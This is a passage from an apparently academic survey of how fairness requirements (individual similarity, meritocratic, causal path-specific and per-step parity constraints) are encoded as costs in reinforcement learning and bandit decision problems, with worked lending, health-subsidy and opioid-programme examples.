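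The demand to treat similar people alike cannot always be written as linear limits on the occupancy measure. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are at distance zero, so applicants in the two states must have the same chance of a loan. A lender who approves everyone spends 80% of the time in $x$ and 20% in $y$, because loans improve people's records. A lender who refuses everyone spends 20% in $x$ and 80% in $y$. Both lenders satisfy the condition, so if the limits were linear, the average of their occupancy measures would also be permitted. But that average spends half the time in each state, with loans making up 0.4 of the 0.5 in $x$ and 0.1 of the 0.5 in $y$. The policy recovered from it violates the condition because it approves 80% of applicants in $x$ and 20% in $y$.

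One-shot decisions avoid this difficulty because the lender's choices don't affect who applies. The denominators are then fixed numbers and the condition is linear again, which is why the linear program of Dwork and colleagues works.

If a designer replaces all the pairwise limits with a single cost, the average excess over all pairs, a policy can meet the limit while still breaking the rule for some pairs. A pair's excess is the amount by which its difference in treatment goes over $L\,d(x,y)$, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose the average is limited to 0.05. If nine pairs have no excess and one has an excess of 0.4, the average is 0.04 and the policy passes, even though the gap between the tenth pair's chances of a loan is 40 percentage points larger than the rule allows. With 499,500 pairs, the same limit allows more than 62,000 pairs to have an excess of 0.4.

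*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) distinguishes individual criteria, which bind on specific pairs of people, from group criteria, which bind on averages. Limiting the average excess, meaning the amount by which differences in treatment exceed what similarity allows, therefore turns an individual criterion into a statistical one. Limiting the largest excess would protect every pair, but it would again require comparing all the pairs. In either case the excess changes with the policy, so the designer can't assign it to states and actions in advance as a fixed cost.

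When Dwork and colleagues also want parity between two groups, they keep the full condition for every pair of people within a group. For pairs from different groups, they can only bound the average amount by which the difference in treatment exceeds the limit.

### What the condition costs when decisions are one-step

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, calculate how much reward the condition costs. A *contextual bandit* is a decision problem in which a new person arrives each round, the system sees the person's features and picks an action, and the choice has no effect on who arrives next. Xue and colleagues allow two actions and require the chance of choosing the first to satisfy the similarity condition over all possible features. Their result rests on these assumptions:

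- People arrive independently, and every part of the range of features has some people in it, without extreme crowding anywhere.
- The expected reward of each action is a linear function of the features, with bounded coefficients.
- The boundary where both actions are equally good runs through the interior of the range of features, so each action is better for a reasonable share of people.

Without a fairness condition, the best policy switches abruptly from one action to the other at the boundary. The condition makes this switch gradual. Xue and colleagues prove that the best fair policy randomises only within a distance of 1/L from the boundary and matches the unconstrained policy everywhere else.

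The share of people in the band is roughly proportional to $1/L$. Within the band, the difference in reward between the two actions is also at most proportional to $1/L$, because it grows steadily from zero at the boundary. Multiplying the share of people by the loss per person gives a total loss proportional to $1/L^2$, so doubling $L$ cuts the loss to about a quarter. Xue and colleagues prove that no fair policy can improve on this rate once $L$ is large enough for the band to fit inside the range of features.

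A simple lending example has an exact solution. Each applicant has a score $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, a loan earns $x - 1/2$ on average, and a refusal earns nothing. An unconstrained lender approves everyone above 0.5 and earns 0.125 per applicant. Suppose a fair lender's approval probabilities for any two applicants can differ by at most $L$ times the difference in their scores. For $L$ of 1 or more, the best fair policy earns $1/(24L^2)$ less per applicant than the unconstrained one.

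| L | Scores at which the lender randomises | Profit lost per applicant | Share of best profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.0417 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.0104 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.0026 | 2% |

Below $L = 1$, the loss is instead $1/8 - L/12$, so it rises towards the full 0.125 as $L$ falls to zero, where the lender has to give everyone the same chance.

A value of $L$ can be interpreted only alongside the distance used with it, because doubling every distance has the same effect as doubling $L$. This limits what we can conclude from the paper's tests on real data. Xue and colleagues used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and accuracy rose from 74.3% at $L = 0.25$ to 76.8% at $L = 4$. They derived their distance from a standard statistical technique that compressed 12 features into three. The distance reflects how the data vary, but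 nobody judged whether it reflects relevant similarity between people.

The best fair policy is also hard to learn. An unconstrained learner only has to find the boundary, but a fair one must also learn how many people are on each side, because that determines which way the gradual change should lean. With at most three features, the total reward lost while learning grows as the square root of the number of rounds. With $m \ge 4$ features, it grows as the number of rounds to the power $(m-2)/(m-1)$. A hundred times as many rounds then multiplies the loss by about 10 with three features, 22 with four and 60 with ten, ignoring logarithmic factors. Xue and colleagues prove that these rates are the best possible for one common choice of distance. Their methods satisfy the similarity condition in every round, starting with a phase in which everyone has a 50% chance of each action.

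None of this automatically carries over to an MDP. The 1/L² argument relies on the assumptions that mistakes near the boundary cause little loss and that a fixed share of people is near it. When loans change borrowers' records, the policy affects how many people end up near the boundary.

### Never favour the worse option

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017) proposed a different notion of individual fairness in the paper that began the study of fairness in reinforcement learning. They compare the options available in one state, such as hiring from one pool of applicants or another. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Their rule is:

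$$\text{if } Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a'), \text{ then } \pi(a\mid s) \ge \pi(a'\mid s)$$

The decision-maker may never give an option a higher probability than another option with an equal or higher long-term value, so two equally valuable options must have equal probability. Earlier work on bandits applied the same rule to immediate rewards. Jabbari and colleagues use long-term value because a rule about immediate rewards would prevent a firm from accepting lower immediate rewards, for example by hiring from an unfamiliar pool, to build a stronger workforce later.

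An optimal policy can satisfy this rule without giving up any long-term value. It chooses only actions with the highest long-term value, so a worse action never gets more probability than a better one. If several actions tie for the highest value, the policy can give them equal probability.

The rule also fits the format of a cost limit when the values are known. Both actions belong to the same state, so their probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels to leave the linear constraint $\Lambda(s,a) \ge \Lambda(s,a')$. Without other constraints, a designer who knows the values doesn't need this limit, since an optimal policy already meets it.

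The rule is hard to satisfy while the system is still learning. Jabbari and colleagues require it to hold, with high probability, for every decision during learning, because those decisions also affect real people. Until the system has learned which of two options is better, it has to treat them equally. Many efficient learning methods instead favour options that might turn out well.

Jabbari and colleagues use a chain of $n$ states to show how much the fairness rule can slow learning. In each state, one action moves a step forward and the other returns to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except that the last may give 1. Until the learner reaches the end, it can't tell whether moving forward is better or both actions are equally good, so it has to choose between them at random with equal probability. Reaching the end then takes an unbroken run of forward moves. A run of 10 takes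 2,046 moves on average, and a run of 20 takes about 2.1 million, whereas a learner without the fairness rule could get there in 20.

With $k$ actions, the time needed grows as $k^n$, exponentially in the number of states, while ordinary learning methods need only polynomial time. The theorem therefore shows that no method can guarantee both exact fairness and reasonably fast learning in every MDP. The chain is a worst case, so a particular lending or hiring problem may not take exponential time.

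Jabbari and colleagues then tried two ways of loosening the rule. One of them, allowing a worse action to have slightly higher probability than a better one, doesn't help much. With two actions and a tolerance of 0.1, the time still grows as about $1.67^n$ instead of $2^n$.

It helps more to apply the rule only when one action is better than another by more than some amount α. The Fair-E³ algorithm acts at random in unfamiliar states until it can estimate the long-term value of every action there. In familiar states, it discards actions that appear clearly worse than the best one. It then uses only the remaining actions to head for unfamiliar states if it can reach them quickly enough, and otherwise to collect reward.

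Fair-E³ needs time that is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. With two actions, the bound includes a factor of $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is 1,024 for γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues prove that some exponential dependence on 1/(1−γ) is unavoidable. Their approximate version therefore makes fair learning feasible in principle for decision-makers who care mainly about the near future, but its guarantee has little practical value for those who look far ahead.

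### Consistency and merit

The similarity condition prevents arbitrary distinctions between people who are close under the chosen distance. It doesn't guarantee anyone good treatment, since a lender can satisfy it by refusing every applicant.

The condition also doesn't require that better applicants have better chances. Suppose a lender replaces every chance $p$ with $1-p$, so that an applicant who had a 90% chance now has 10%. The differences between people stay the same size, so the condition still holds. Räz (2022) proves in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that the condition also allows a more targeted reversal of scores. A decision-maker can reverse the order within a band of scores that contains mostly members of one group, and lower all the scores above the band to match. Weaker members of the group then rank above stronger ones, much as in the example of deliberately choosing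 unqualified people. A prejudiced lender might do this, although a lender interested only in profit has no reason to.

The similarity condition does little to limit how differently people who are far apart can be treated. Dwork and colleagues consider a minority that makes up 10% of the population. Nine in ten of its members have low credit scores, as do an equal number of people from the majority, and the distance places everyone with a low score far from everyone with a high score. A prejudiced company can show a hostile advertisement to everyone with a low score, driving away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, without breaking the condition. The condition guarantees near-parity between groups only if the groups are close to each other under the chosen distance.

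The rule of Jabbari and colleagues forbids favouring a worse option over a better one in the same state, but it does not require the decision-maker to favour the better one. Jabbari and colleagues point out that a firm can hire only from group A when A is the better choice and toss a coin between the groups when B is. If each group is better half the time, A gets 75% of the jobs. The rule also compares only the options available at one moment, so it does not cover two applicants who arrive in different months.

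Critics of both notions focus on the quantities those notions take as given. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that consistency is empty without a substantive idea of fairness to define the distance. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* notes that agreeing on a distance would seem to require solving a hard fairness problem first. Dwork and colleagues can reply that lenders and colleges already rely on implicit distances, and that publishing them lets others object. This is a good reason to make the distance explicit, but it doesn't show that people would agree on one.

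*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) extends the criticism to merit, arguing that a person's "quality" is as contested as similarity and that work on merit-based fairness plays this down. The problem is worse in Jabbari and colleagues' version, which defines quality as long-term value to the decision-maker. If customers avoid a shop because of an employee's race, that employee brings in less profit, so the rule permits the shop to favour somebody else.

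## How is a causal effect of race or gender turned into a cost?

A causal limit restricts how much a decision, or its result, would change if a person's race or gender were different, whereas a parity limit applies to a gap between groups whatever its cause. To calculate the effect of race or gender, a designer needs a model of what causes what.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Balakrishnan and colleagues use the example of a government that decides who gets subsidised health care. Gender affects health, and health affects the decision. If the government also takes gender into account, the graph also has an arrow directly from gender to the decision.

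For each variable, a *structural causal model* adds an equation that calculates it from its direct causes and a background factor, which stands for everything the model leaves out. For example, a person's health might depend on gender and on a background factor that covers genes, diet and luck.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. The designer then recalculates every variable it affects, directly or indirectly, and leaves the background factors unchanged. This differs from comparing the men and women in a dataset, who may also differ in ways that gender did not cause.

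Nobody can carry out this intervention on race or gender, and it isn't obvious what it would mean. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) notes that a designer has to specify what "changing an individual's race" involves. One answer is to change only what the decision-maker perceives, for example by putting a different name on a job application. That can measure the direct effect of race on a decision, but not the effect of race on someone's schooling or health.

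### Effects along chosen paths

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, define a single quantity that covers most earlier causal measures of fairness, the *path-specific counterfactual effect*. In the form that Balakrishnan and colleagues use, it is

$$\mathrm{PCE}_\sigma(Y \mid x_0 \to x_1,\, o) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{x_1|\sigma,\; x_0|\bar\sigma} \,\big|\, o\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{x_0} \,\big|\, o\big]$$

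Here $Y$ is the outcome, $\sigma$ is the set of causal paths the designer wants to examine, and $\bar\sigma$ is the set of all other paths. In the first term, the attribute changes from $x_0$ to $x_1$ along the paths in $\sigma$ but stays at $x_0$ along the others. In the second term, it stays at $x_0$ along every path. Both averages cover only people with the observed features $o$, or the whole population if $o$ is empty.

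Suppose the probability of illness is 0.5 for women and 0.3 for men. The government gives a subsidy to women with probability 0.8 if they are ill and 0.2 if they are well. Both probabilities are 0.1 higher for men. The table shows the average chance of a subsidy for each combination of health and treatment.

| | Health as a woman | Health as a man |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as a woman | 0.50 | 0.38 |
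| Treated as a man | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Changing woman to man along every path lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.48, a total effect of −0.02. Making the change only along the path through health lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.38, an effect of −0.12, because men are less often ill. Making the change only along the direct path raises it from 0.50 to 0.60, an effect of +0.10.

This policy passes if the designer limits the size of the total effect to 0.05, but fails if the same limit applies to the direct path. The total effect is small only because the bonus for men almost cancels the effect of their better health. Without the bonus, the total effect would be −0.12, which is over the limit in size, so a limit on the total effect can encourage a government to use gender directly.

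Choosing which causal paths to restrict is a moral question. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, discuss a child-protection hotline that decides which families to visit. They consider a direct effect of race on that decision clearly impermissible, but an effect through behaviour that predicts abuse may be acceptable. They expect policymakers, legal experts, ethicists or the public to settle such questions.

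The effects along separate paths do not always add up to the total. Suppose the government instead gives men a bonus of 0.2 only when they are ill. The effect through health is still −0.12 and the direct effect is still +0.10, but the total is −0.06. The remaining −0.04 arises because men are ill less often and so collect the bonus less often. Limiting the effect along each path therefore doesn't necessarily limit the total.

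Paths can also share a variable. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' model of college admissions, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both an applicant's real preparation and their test score. A college might allow race to affect admission through preparation, but not through access to test coaching. The designer calculates the forbidden effect by changing opportunities in the equation for the test score but not in the equation for preparation.

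### From an effect to a cost function

The signed cost from demographic parity can often be used for the total effect. If gender and the outcome have no common cause, intervening to make everyone a man gives the same average outcome as looking at actual men. The total effect then equals the gap between the groups, so a limit on it is the same as a parity limit. The total effect and the gap can differ if, for example, one ethnic group lives mostly in a region with poor hospitals, because the gap then includes the influence of the region and the causal effect of ethnicity may not.

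The direct effect requires a comparison between women and men with the same health. Nabi and colleagues estimate such effects by weighting the data, and the same weights turn the effect into a cost. For the subsidy, the cost of giving one to a person of gender $g$ and health $h$ is

$$c(g,h) = \frac{\mathbf{1}(g=\text{man})}{p_\text{man}}\cdot\frac{P(h\mid \text{woman})}{P(h\mid \text{man})} - \frac{\mathbf{1}(g=\text{woman})}{p_\text{woman}}$$

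The ratio in the middle gives extra weight to ill men, so that illness is as common among the weighted men as among women. If half the population is male, a subsidy has a cost of 3.33 for an ill man, 1.43 for a well man and −2 for a woman. Subsidies to these three groups make up 13.5%, 10.5% and 25% of all decisions. The expected cost is 3.33 × 0.135 + 1.43 × 0.105 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10, which is the direct effect.

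These weights are fixed as long as subsidies don't affect later health, but in an MDP subsidies usually do. If the government gives men more subsidies and their health improves, $P(h\mid\text{man})$ changes, and so does the cost of a subsidy to an ill man. This is a *policy-dependent cost*, meaning that its value at a given state and action changes with the policy. Its expected total is no longer linear in the occupancy measure, so the linear program for parity doesn't apply. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that causal costs can depend on the policy, although the solver they use assumes fixed costs.

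With repeated decisions, the timing of an effect also matters. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, add up how much each group's qualifications improve under a lending policy, then use two imaginary comparisons to split the gap between the groups into three parts.

1. In the first, the lender refuses everyone. Any gap that remains comes from the environment.
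2. In the second, applicants pass through the same states as under the real policy, but the calculation counts each round's gain as if the lender had refused them. The difference from the first comparison is the delayed effect, which comes from where earlier loans have led people.
3. The difference between the real policy and the second comparison is the direct effect of the loans themselves.

Lear and Zhang penalize the squared gap in the lender's objective instead of setting a limit on it. In simulated lending, their method produced smaller gaps than methods designed for other fairness goals. Training changed the direct effect more than the delayed one.

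Another rule applies to single decisions and requires that people who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. This rule removes the direct effect if the groups spend their time in states with similar benefits. If they don't, a lender can't both follow the rule and remove the direct effect, so making each decision fairly can conflict with closing the long-run gap.

### The SCALES framework

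Balakrishnan and colleagues include path-specific effects in SCALES, their general method for stating fairness principles. SCALES has three components, and a principle may use more than one.

The *utility component* is the rule for combining people's individual rewards, such as maximin. The *non-causal component* limits a quantity that the designer can calculate from the policy's decisions and their results without knowing what caused them. Equity theory, for example, requires rewards to be proportional to contributions, so the limit applies to differences between people's ratios of reward to contribution. The *causal component* limits a path-specific effect.

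For the causal component, the designer chooses a sensitive attribute, an outcome, a set of paths and any features to condition on. The causal principles in SCALES differ mostly in the last three choices.

| Principle | Outcome | Paths | Features to condition on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group procedural fairness | Decision | All | None |
| Individual procedural fairness | Decision | All | The person's other features |
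| Path-specific procedural fairness | Decision | Direct only | None |
| Group outcome fairness | Result | All | None |
| Individual outcome fairness | Result | All | The person's other features |
| Luck egalitarianism | Result | All | None |

Luck egalitarianism is the view that nobody should be worse off because of something beyond their control. Writing it as a cost limit involves the same choices as for group outcome fairness, but the limit restricts the effect in only one direction, so that the attribute may not make people worse off.

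In the subsidy example, the policy meets a limit of 0.05 for group procedural fairness, where the effect is −0.02, but exceeds it for path-specific procedural fairness, where the effect is +0.10. Wu and colleagues point out that the formula also covers combinations that earlier work had not studied, such as indirect discrimination against an individual.

Whether the effect is measured on decisions or results matters just as much. In the benefit formula of Balakrishnan and colleagues, an employed citizen who is ill scores 5 with a subsidy and 4 without one, while one who is healthy scores 0 either way. With the illness rates above, employed women average 2.40 under the example policy and employed men 1.47. Changing woman to man therefore has an effect of −0.93 on results but only −0.02 on decisions.

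No subsidy policy can remove this difference. Women average at least 2.0 even if none of them gets a subsidy, and men average at most 1.5 even if all of them get one, so an outcome limit below 0.5 would rule out every policy.

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies when a policy can be fair in both its decisions and their results. Suppose the policy chooses between two actions and must treat men and women with the same recorded features alike. If one group does better on average under both actions, it stays ahead under any such policy, so the average results can't be equal. For instance, a job-training programme might admit people equally, while some of them lack the transport or childcare to finish it.

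### Would the same person have been different?

The two individual principles in the table require comparing a person with the same person of a different gender. Bian and colleagues imagine Nancy, who scored 59 on an admissions test but would have scored 50 as a man. Under individual procedural fairness, her chance of admission must equal the chance she would have had as a man with a score of 50. A rule that treats equal scores equally would instead give her the same chance as a man who scored 59.

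Calculating Nancy's other score takes three steps. *Abduction* uses what is known about her to infer the background factors in her case. *Action* changes her gender in the model. *Prediction* then recalculates her score with the same background factors.

The first step can be impossible even with perfect data about averages. In the subsidy example, 50% of women and 30% of men are ill, but these rates don't determine whether a particular ill woman would be ill as a man. Some people would be ill either way, some only as a woman, some only as a man, and some never. The share of ill women who would also be ill as men could be anywhere from 0%, if nobody would be ill either way, to 60%, if as many people as possible would be.

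Under the example policy, an ill woman has a 0.8 chance of a subsidy. As a man, she would have a chance of 0.66 if the first assumption is right and 0.30 if the second is. The effect is therefore between −0.50 and −0.14 for ill women, and it is between +0.10 and +0.46 for healthy women. The average over all women is −0.02 in every case, so a policy can meet a limit on the average effect and still have large effects in opposite directions on the two groups.

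Removing these individual effects completely can make a policy useless. Suppose the population includes ill women, healthy women, ill men and healthy men. If an ill woman had been a man, she might have been ill or healthy, so her chance of a subsidy must be a weighted average of the chances for ill and healthy men. By the same reasoning, the chance for each of the other types must be a weighted average of the two chances for the opposite gender. The highest of the four chances can equal such an average only if all four are the same, so the government would have to ignore illness as well as gender.

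Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under one prominent causal definition of fairness, a college has to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications. Some of the fair policies in Balakrishnan and colleagues' subsidy simulations also refused everyone. A tolerance above zero weakens the requirement, but it is harder to meet the more a decision depends on features that race or gender affects.

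### When the causal model is incomplete

A designer who knows every equation can calculate an effect by running the model twice with the same background factors, but designers rarely know them all. For average effects, the causal graph and data on every important variable can be enough, because the weights described above can replace the missing equations. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume there are no unobserved common causes, meaning hidden factors that affect two or more variables in the model.

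If such factors exist, two different causal models can fit the data equally well and give different effects, and more data of the same kind won't show which model is right. The same problem can arise when a variable lies on both a permitted and a forbidden path, as educational opportunities do in the admissions example. Calculating the effect then requires knowing what happens to a person when the variable has two different values at once, which has never been observed.

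Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest and largest effects that are consistent with the data. They sort people into types according to how each variable would respond to its causes, like the four types of illness above. The data limit how common each type can be, and the effect is a weighted sum of the types' shares, so a linear program can find both bounds. The policy is fair if both bounds are within the tolerance, and unfair if both are beyond it on the same side. Otherwise, the data don't determine whether it is fair.

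The method was tested on simulated data with a hidden common cause, where the true effect could be calculated for four groups of people. The bounds always contained the true effect but were too wide to be of much use. For one group they ran from −0.46 to 0.54, while the true effect was 0.05. The method did better on census data, with no hidden cause assumed. With a tolerance of 0.1, it found unfair effects in four of eight groups and a fair result in one, and left three undecided.

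Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest using the upper bound in a constraint when there are hidden common causes. This is cautious, but bounds this wide would rule out many fair policies. In the simulated data, the true effect was within 0.1 for three of the four groups, while every upper bound was above 0.4. A limit on the size of an effect also needs the lower bound, since the effect could be strongly negative.

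A system that learns while it makes decisions also never observes what would have happened if a person's race or gender had been different. *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* (Huh, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies this problem in a contextual bandit, where each decision has no effect on who arrives next. The limit applies to the difference between a person's expected reward and what it would have been with a different protected attribute. The system is told how the person's features would have changed, but has to learn how features affect rewards.

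Huh and colleagues construct two possible worlds in which all observable rewards follow the same pattern but different actions are fair. The learner can never tell from experience which world it is in. In at least one of them, its lost reward and its violations of the limit together average at least one eighth of a unit per round, however long it runs.

The learner can avoid this if people's features vary enough to reveal every relevant relationship. Even then, the combined loss can grow as the number of rounds to the power 2/3, so a hundred times as many rounds means about 22 times the loss. This is because the only action that reveals whether a higher-reward action is fair may itself have a poor reward. The learner must either take that action often or risk a long run of unfair decisions. Huh and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic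 factors.

### Learning from a "fair world"

A designer can alter the data instead of constraining the policy. Nabi and colleagues look for the probability distribution that is closest to the real one while keeping the forbidden effects at zero or within a tolerance. They call this distribution a "fair world" and learn the policy under it.

Nabi and colleagues alter only the distribution of the sensitive attribute and its effect on the *mediators*, the variables through which the attribute's influence is allowed to pass. They leave decisions and their results unrestricted. They prove that the forbidden effects then stay at zero in the altered distribution under any policy, so the search for the best policy needs no fairness constraint.

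The difficulty arises when the policy is used, because new cases come from the real world. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) discusses the same difficulty for predictions. Nabi and colleagues ignore a new person's actual attribute and mediators, and either average over the possible values or replace them with random draws from the fair world. For the child-protection hotline, this would mean ignoring a family's own record of behaviour that predicts abuse, even though the designer had decided that this behaviour was legitimate to consider.

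In a simulation with 5,000 cases and two decisions each, Nabi and colleagues reduced a forbidden effect of 1.9 on the final outcome to within 0.1 of zero. With one learning method, the average outcome fell from 7.2 to 6.1, which was still better than the 4.8 from the decisions in the original data.

They also used records of 5,278 Black and white defendants from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The best policy depended on how much weight the designer gave to the harm of releasing someone who then reoffends. For most weights, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in detention compared with the unconstrained policy, but did not close it.

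Balakrishnan and colleagues object that a policy learned in an altered distribution may not be fair in the real one. They consider the total effect of gender on a decision. When the method estimates this effect by weighting the data, it can alter only the proportion of men and women, and the effect doesn't depend on that proportion. In the subsidy example, the effect is −0.02 whether women make up 10% or 90% of the population.

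This is a sound objection to changing the proportions alone, but it does not account for how Nabi and colleagues treat new cases. For a single decision, a policy that averages over the attribute and the mediators uses only features that the attribute does not affect, so gender cannot influence the decision in the real world either. The objection is stronger for results, because gender can still affect what happens to people after the decision, and for later decisions that use those results.

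*Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) raises a different objection, that the method requires complex counterfactual calculations and relies on imagining a change to the sensitive attribute. The paper focuses instead on what a decision-maker can achieve with the available actions. The objection applies equally to the causal limits in SCALES.

### Transforming each person's data

*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) transforms the states and rewards so that they no longer depend on the sensitive attribute. It uses a *contextual MDP*, which has different transition probabilities and rewards for each value of the attribute. The paper abbreviates this as "CMDP", which other papers use for a constrained MDP.

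The work grew out of PowerED, a trial of a 12-week programme for people at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, a reinforcement-learning system used a patient's reported pain to choose between a short recorded call, a longer recorded call and a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor. Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, so a system that relies on reported pain could give them less time with counsellors even if it never sees their ethnicity.

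Suppose Hispanic patients report an average pain score of 4 and other patients report an average of 5. A Hispanic patient who reports 6 is two points above the Hispanic average, so Wang and colleagues would estimate that the patient would have reported 7 if not Hispanic. The policy receives both 6 and 7, in a fixed order. A non-Hispanic patient who reports 7 produces the same pair, so the policy has to treat the two patients alike.

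For later weeks, the method predicts each score from the previous week's score, the type of call and the patient's ethnicity, then subtracts this prediction from the actual score. It makes a second prediction from the patient's counterfactual score in the previous week and adds the same difference. The method calculates rewards in a similar way, then averages over the possible values of the attribute.

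If these estimates are correct, every policy that uses only the transformed data is counterfactually fair. Wang and colleagues prove that the best such policy needs only the current set of scores, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find it. They assume that the data reveal each patient's background factor exactly, which gives each patient one counterfactual score instead of a range of possible ones. This assumption lets them avoid the conclusion that everyone must have the same chance.

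They also assume that the background factor simply adds to the score. This fails if, for example, scores are more spread out in one group, because scoring two points above average is then more unusual in the other group. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, match ranks instead. If a patient's score is higher than 90% of those predicted for similar patients in the same group, the counterfactual score is the one higher than 90% of those predicted for similar patients in the other group. This requires only that a higher background factor always means a higher score, and that each score has a single background factor.

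Zhang and colleagues compared both methods on data from 207 PowerED patients. The table shows the estimated share of decisions that would have changed if the patient's attribute had been different.

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| Leaves the attribute out | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 14% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
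| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Leaving the attribute out accounts for most of the improvement. Matching ranks helps further with education and ethnicity, but not with sex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pain scores may contain little information about sex, in which case estimation errors would outweigh any benefit from matching. The comparison also favours their method, because they used their own procedure to estimate the counterfactual decisions, which nobody can observe.

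The data are of little use for estimating how much enforcing fairness reduces reward, because even choosing calls at random gave an estimated total reward within 1% of the best policy's for every attribute.

Transforming the data gives the designer fewer choices than a causal limit does. It aims to remove the attribute's influence on decisions along all paths, including any the designer considers legitimate, and it has no threshold to adjust. Wang and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants a compromise could mix the fair policy with an unconstrained one.

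Their definition also takes past actions as given. If an earlier system gave a Hispanic patient fewer calls with a counsellor, and the patient's pain is worse as a result, the comparison is with a non-Hispanic patient who also got fewer calls. Wang and colleagues considered a stricter definition that would correct for past decisions, but it would lower the best achievable reward.

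## Must the limit hold at every step or only on average?

A cost that adds up gaps over time can hide when they occurred. Suppose a government supports two people, Ana and Ben, for ten steps. Ana gets 6 more than Ben at each of the first five steps and 6 less at each of the last five. The average gap is zero, so the policy meets any limit on the average, even though either Ana or Ben is 6 behind at every step.

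Discounting makes this kind of cancellation harder but still allows it. With γ = 0.9, the early gaps count for more, and the discounted total is 10.1 in Ana's favour. For the total to be zero, Ben would have to be about 10.2 ahead at each of the last five steps, so the decision-maker would have to give him more later than it withheld earlier.

### Which limits are ordinary costs?

A designer can limit a gap over time in at least five ways.

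| What the limit applies to | Is it an ordinary expected cost? |
|---|---|
| The gap at every step | Yes, but each step needs its own limits |
| The average gap over a run of fixed length | Yes |
| The discounted total of the gaps | Yes, this is the standard form |
| The gap between ratios of accumulated totals | No |
| The gap in people's circumstances at the end | Yes, if the run has a fixed length |

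To limit the gap at step 3, the designer includes the step number in the state and uses a cost function that is zero at every other step. Limiting the gap in both directions at each of ten steps takes 20 cost functions. A limit on the final gap uses a cost function that is zero before the last step.

These costs are expected values, so gaps can also cancel across possible runs. If the government tosses a coin at the start and then favours the winner by 6 throughout, the expected gap is zero at every step, but the actual gap is always 6. This matters less for large groups if the government tosses a separate coin for each person, because the group averages will be close to their expected values.

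To keep the gap between two particular people within the limit at every step, the designer can assign a cost of 1 whenever the actual gap exceeds the limit and set the threshold for expected cost to zero. An expected cost of zero means that a breach never happens. This works if the state describes both people, so that the state and action determine the gap.

### Two recipients over ten steps

Balakrishnan and colleagues compare two of these options in a longer version of their health-subsidy example. The government now decides at each of ten steps whether to subsidise two people, and its decisions affect their later health. The difference between their benefits is limited to 4. One version applies this limit to the largest difference at any step, and the other applies it to the average difference over the run.

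Without a fairness limit, the learned policy produced gaps above 4. The policy with the per-step limit kept the gap below 4 at all ten steps. The policy with the averaged limit kept the average gap below 4, but the gap exceeded 4 at some steps, which an averaged limit allows.

Any policy that keeps every gap within 4 also keeps the average within 4, so the best policy under the averaged limit earns at least as much reward as the best one under the per-step limit. Balakrishnan and colleagues report the gaps for this case but not the rewards, so their results don't show how much reward is lost under the stricter limit.

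Their formula for the per-step version also has a flaw. It takes the absolute value of the largest signed gap, when it should take the largest of the absolute values. As written, a run with gaps of +1 and −6 would score 1 and pass.

A per-step limit can be too strict when a benefit cannot be divided. If the government has one subsidy worth 6 to give at each step, and two people need it equally, a limit of 4 on the actual gap between them would force it to give the subsidy to nobody. A limit on the average would let the two people take turns.

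### Parity at every step

*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* gives the most developed theory of per-step limits. For equality of opportunity, it compares applicants who are qualified at each step, whereas Wen and colleagues compare those who were qualified at the start.

The lender sees an applicant's features but not whether the applicant is qualified, although the training data include this. It also has to learn how people respond to decisions. After each batch of data, the method does the following:

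1. It estimates rewards and transition probabilities by counting what happened, and adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried.
2. It finds the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated gap at each step is within a tolerance. The tolerance shrinks as data accumulate.
3. It requires every applicant to have at least a small chance of approval, so that the lender keeps learning about everyone. This minimum also shrinks over time.

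The researchers prove that, with high probability and after enough rounds of learning, both the lost reward and the violation of parity shrink at least as fast as $k^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $k$ is the number of rounds, and each round follows applicants through all the steps. Running a thousand times as many rounds cuts the bound to about a tenth. The guarantee allows some unfairness while the system is learning.

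The violation in this theorem is the average absolute gap over all the steps, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel. But one step can still be much worse than the average. With eight steps, an average gap of 1 percentage point could be a gap of 8 points at one step and none at the others.

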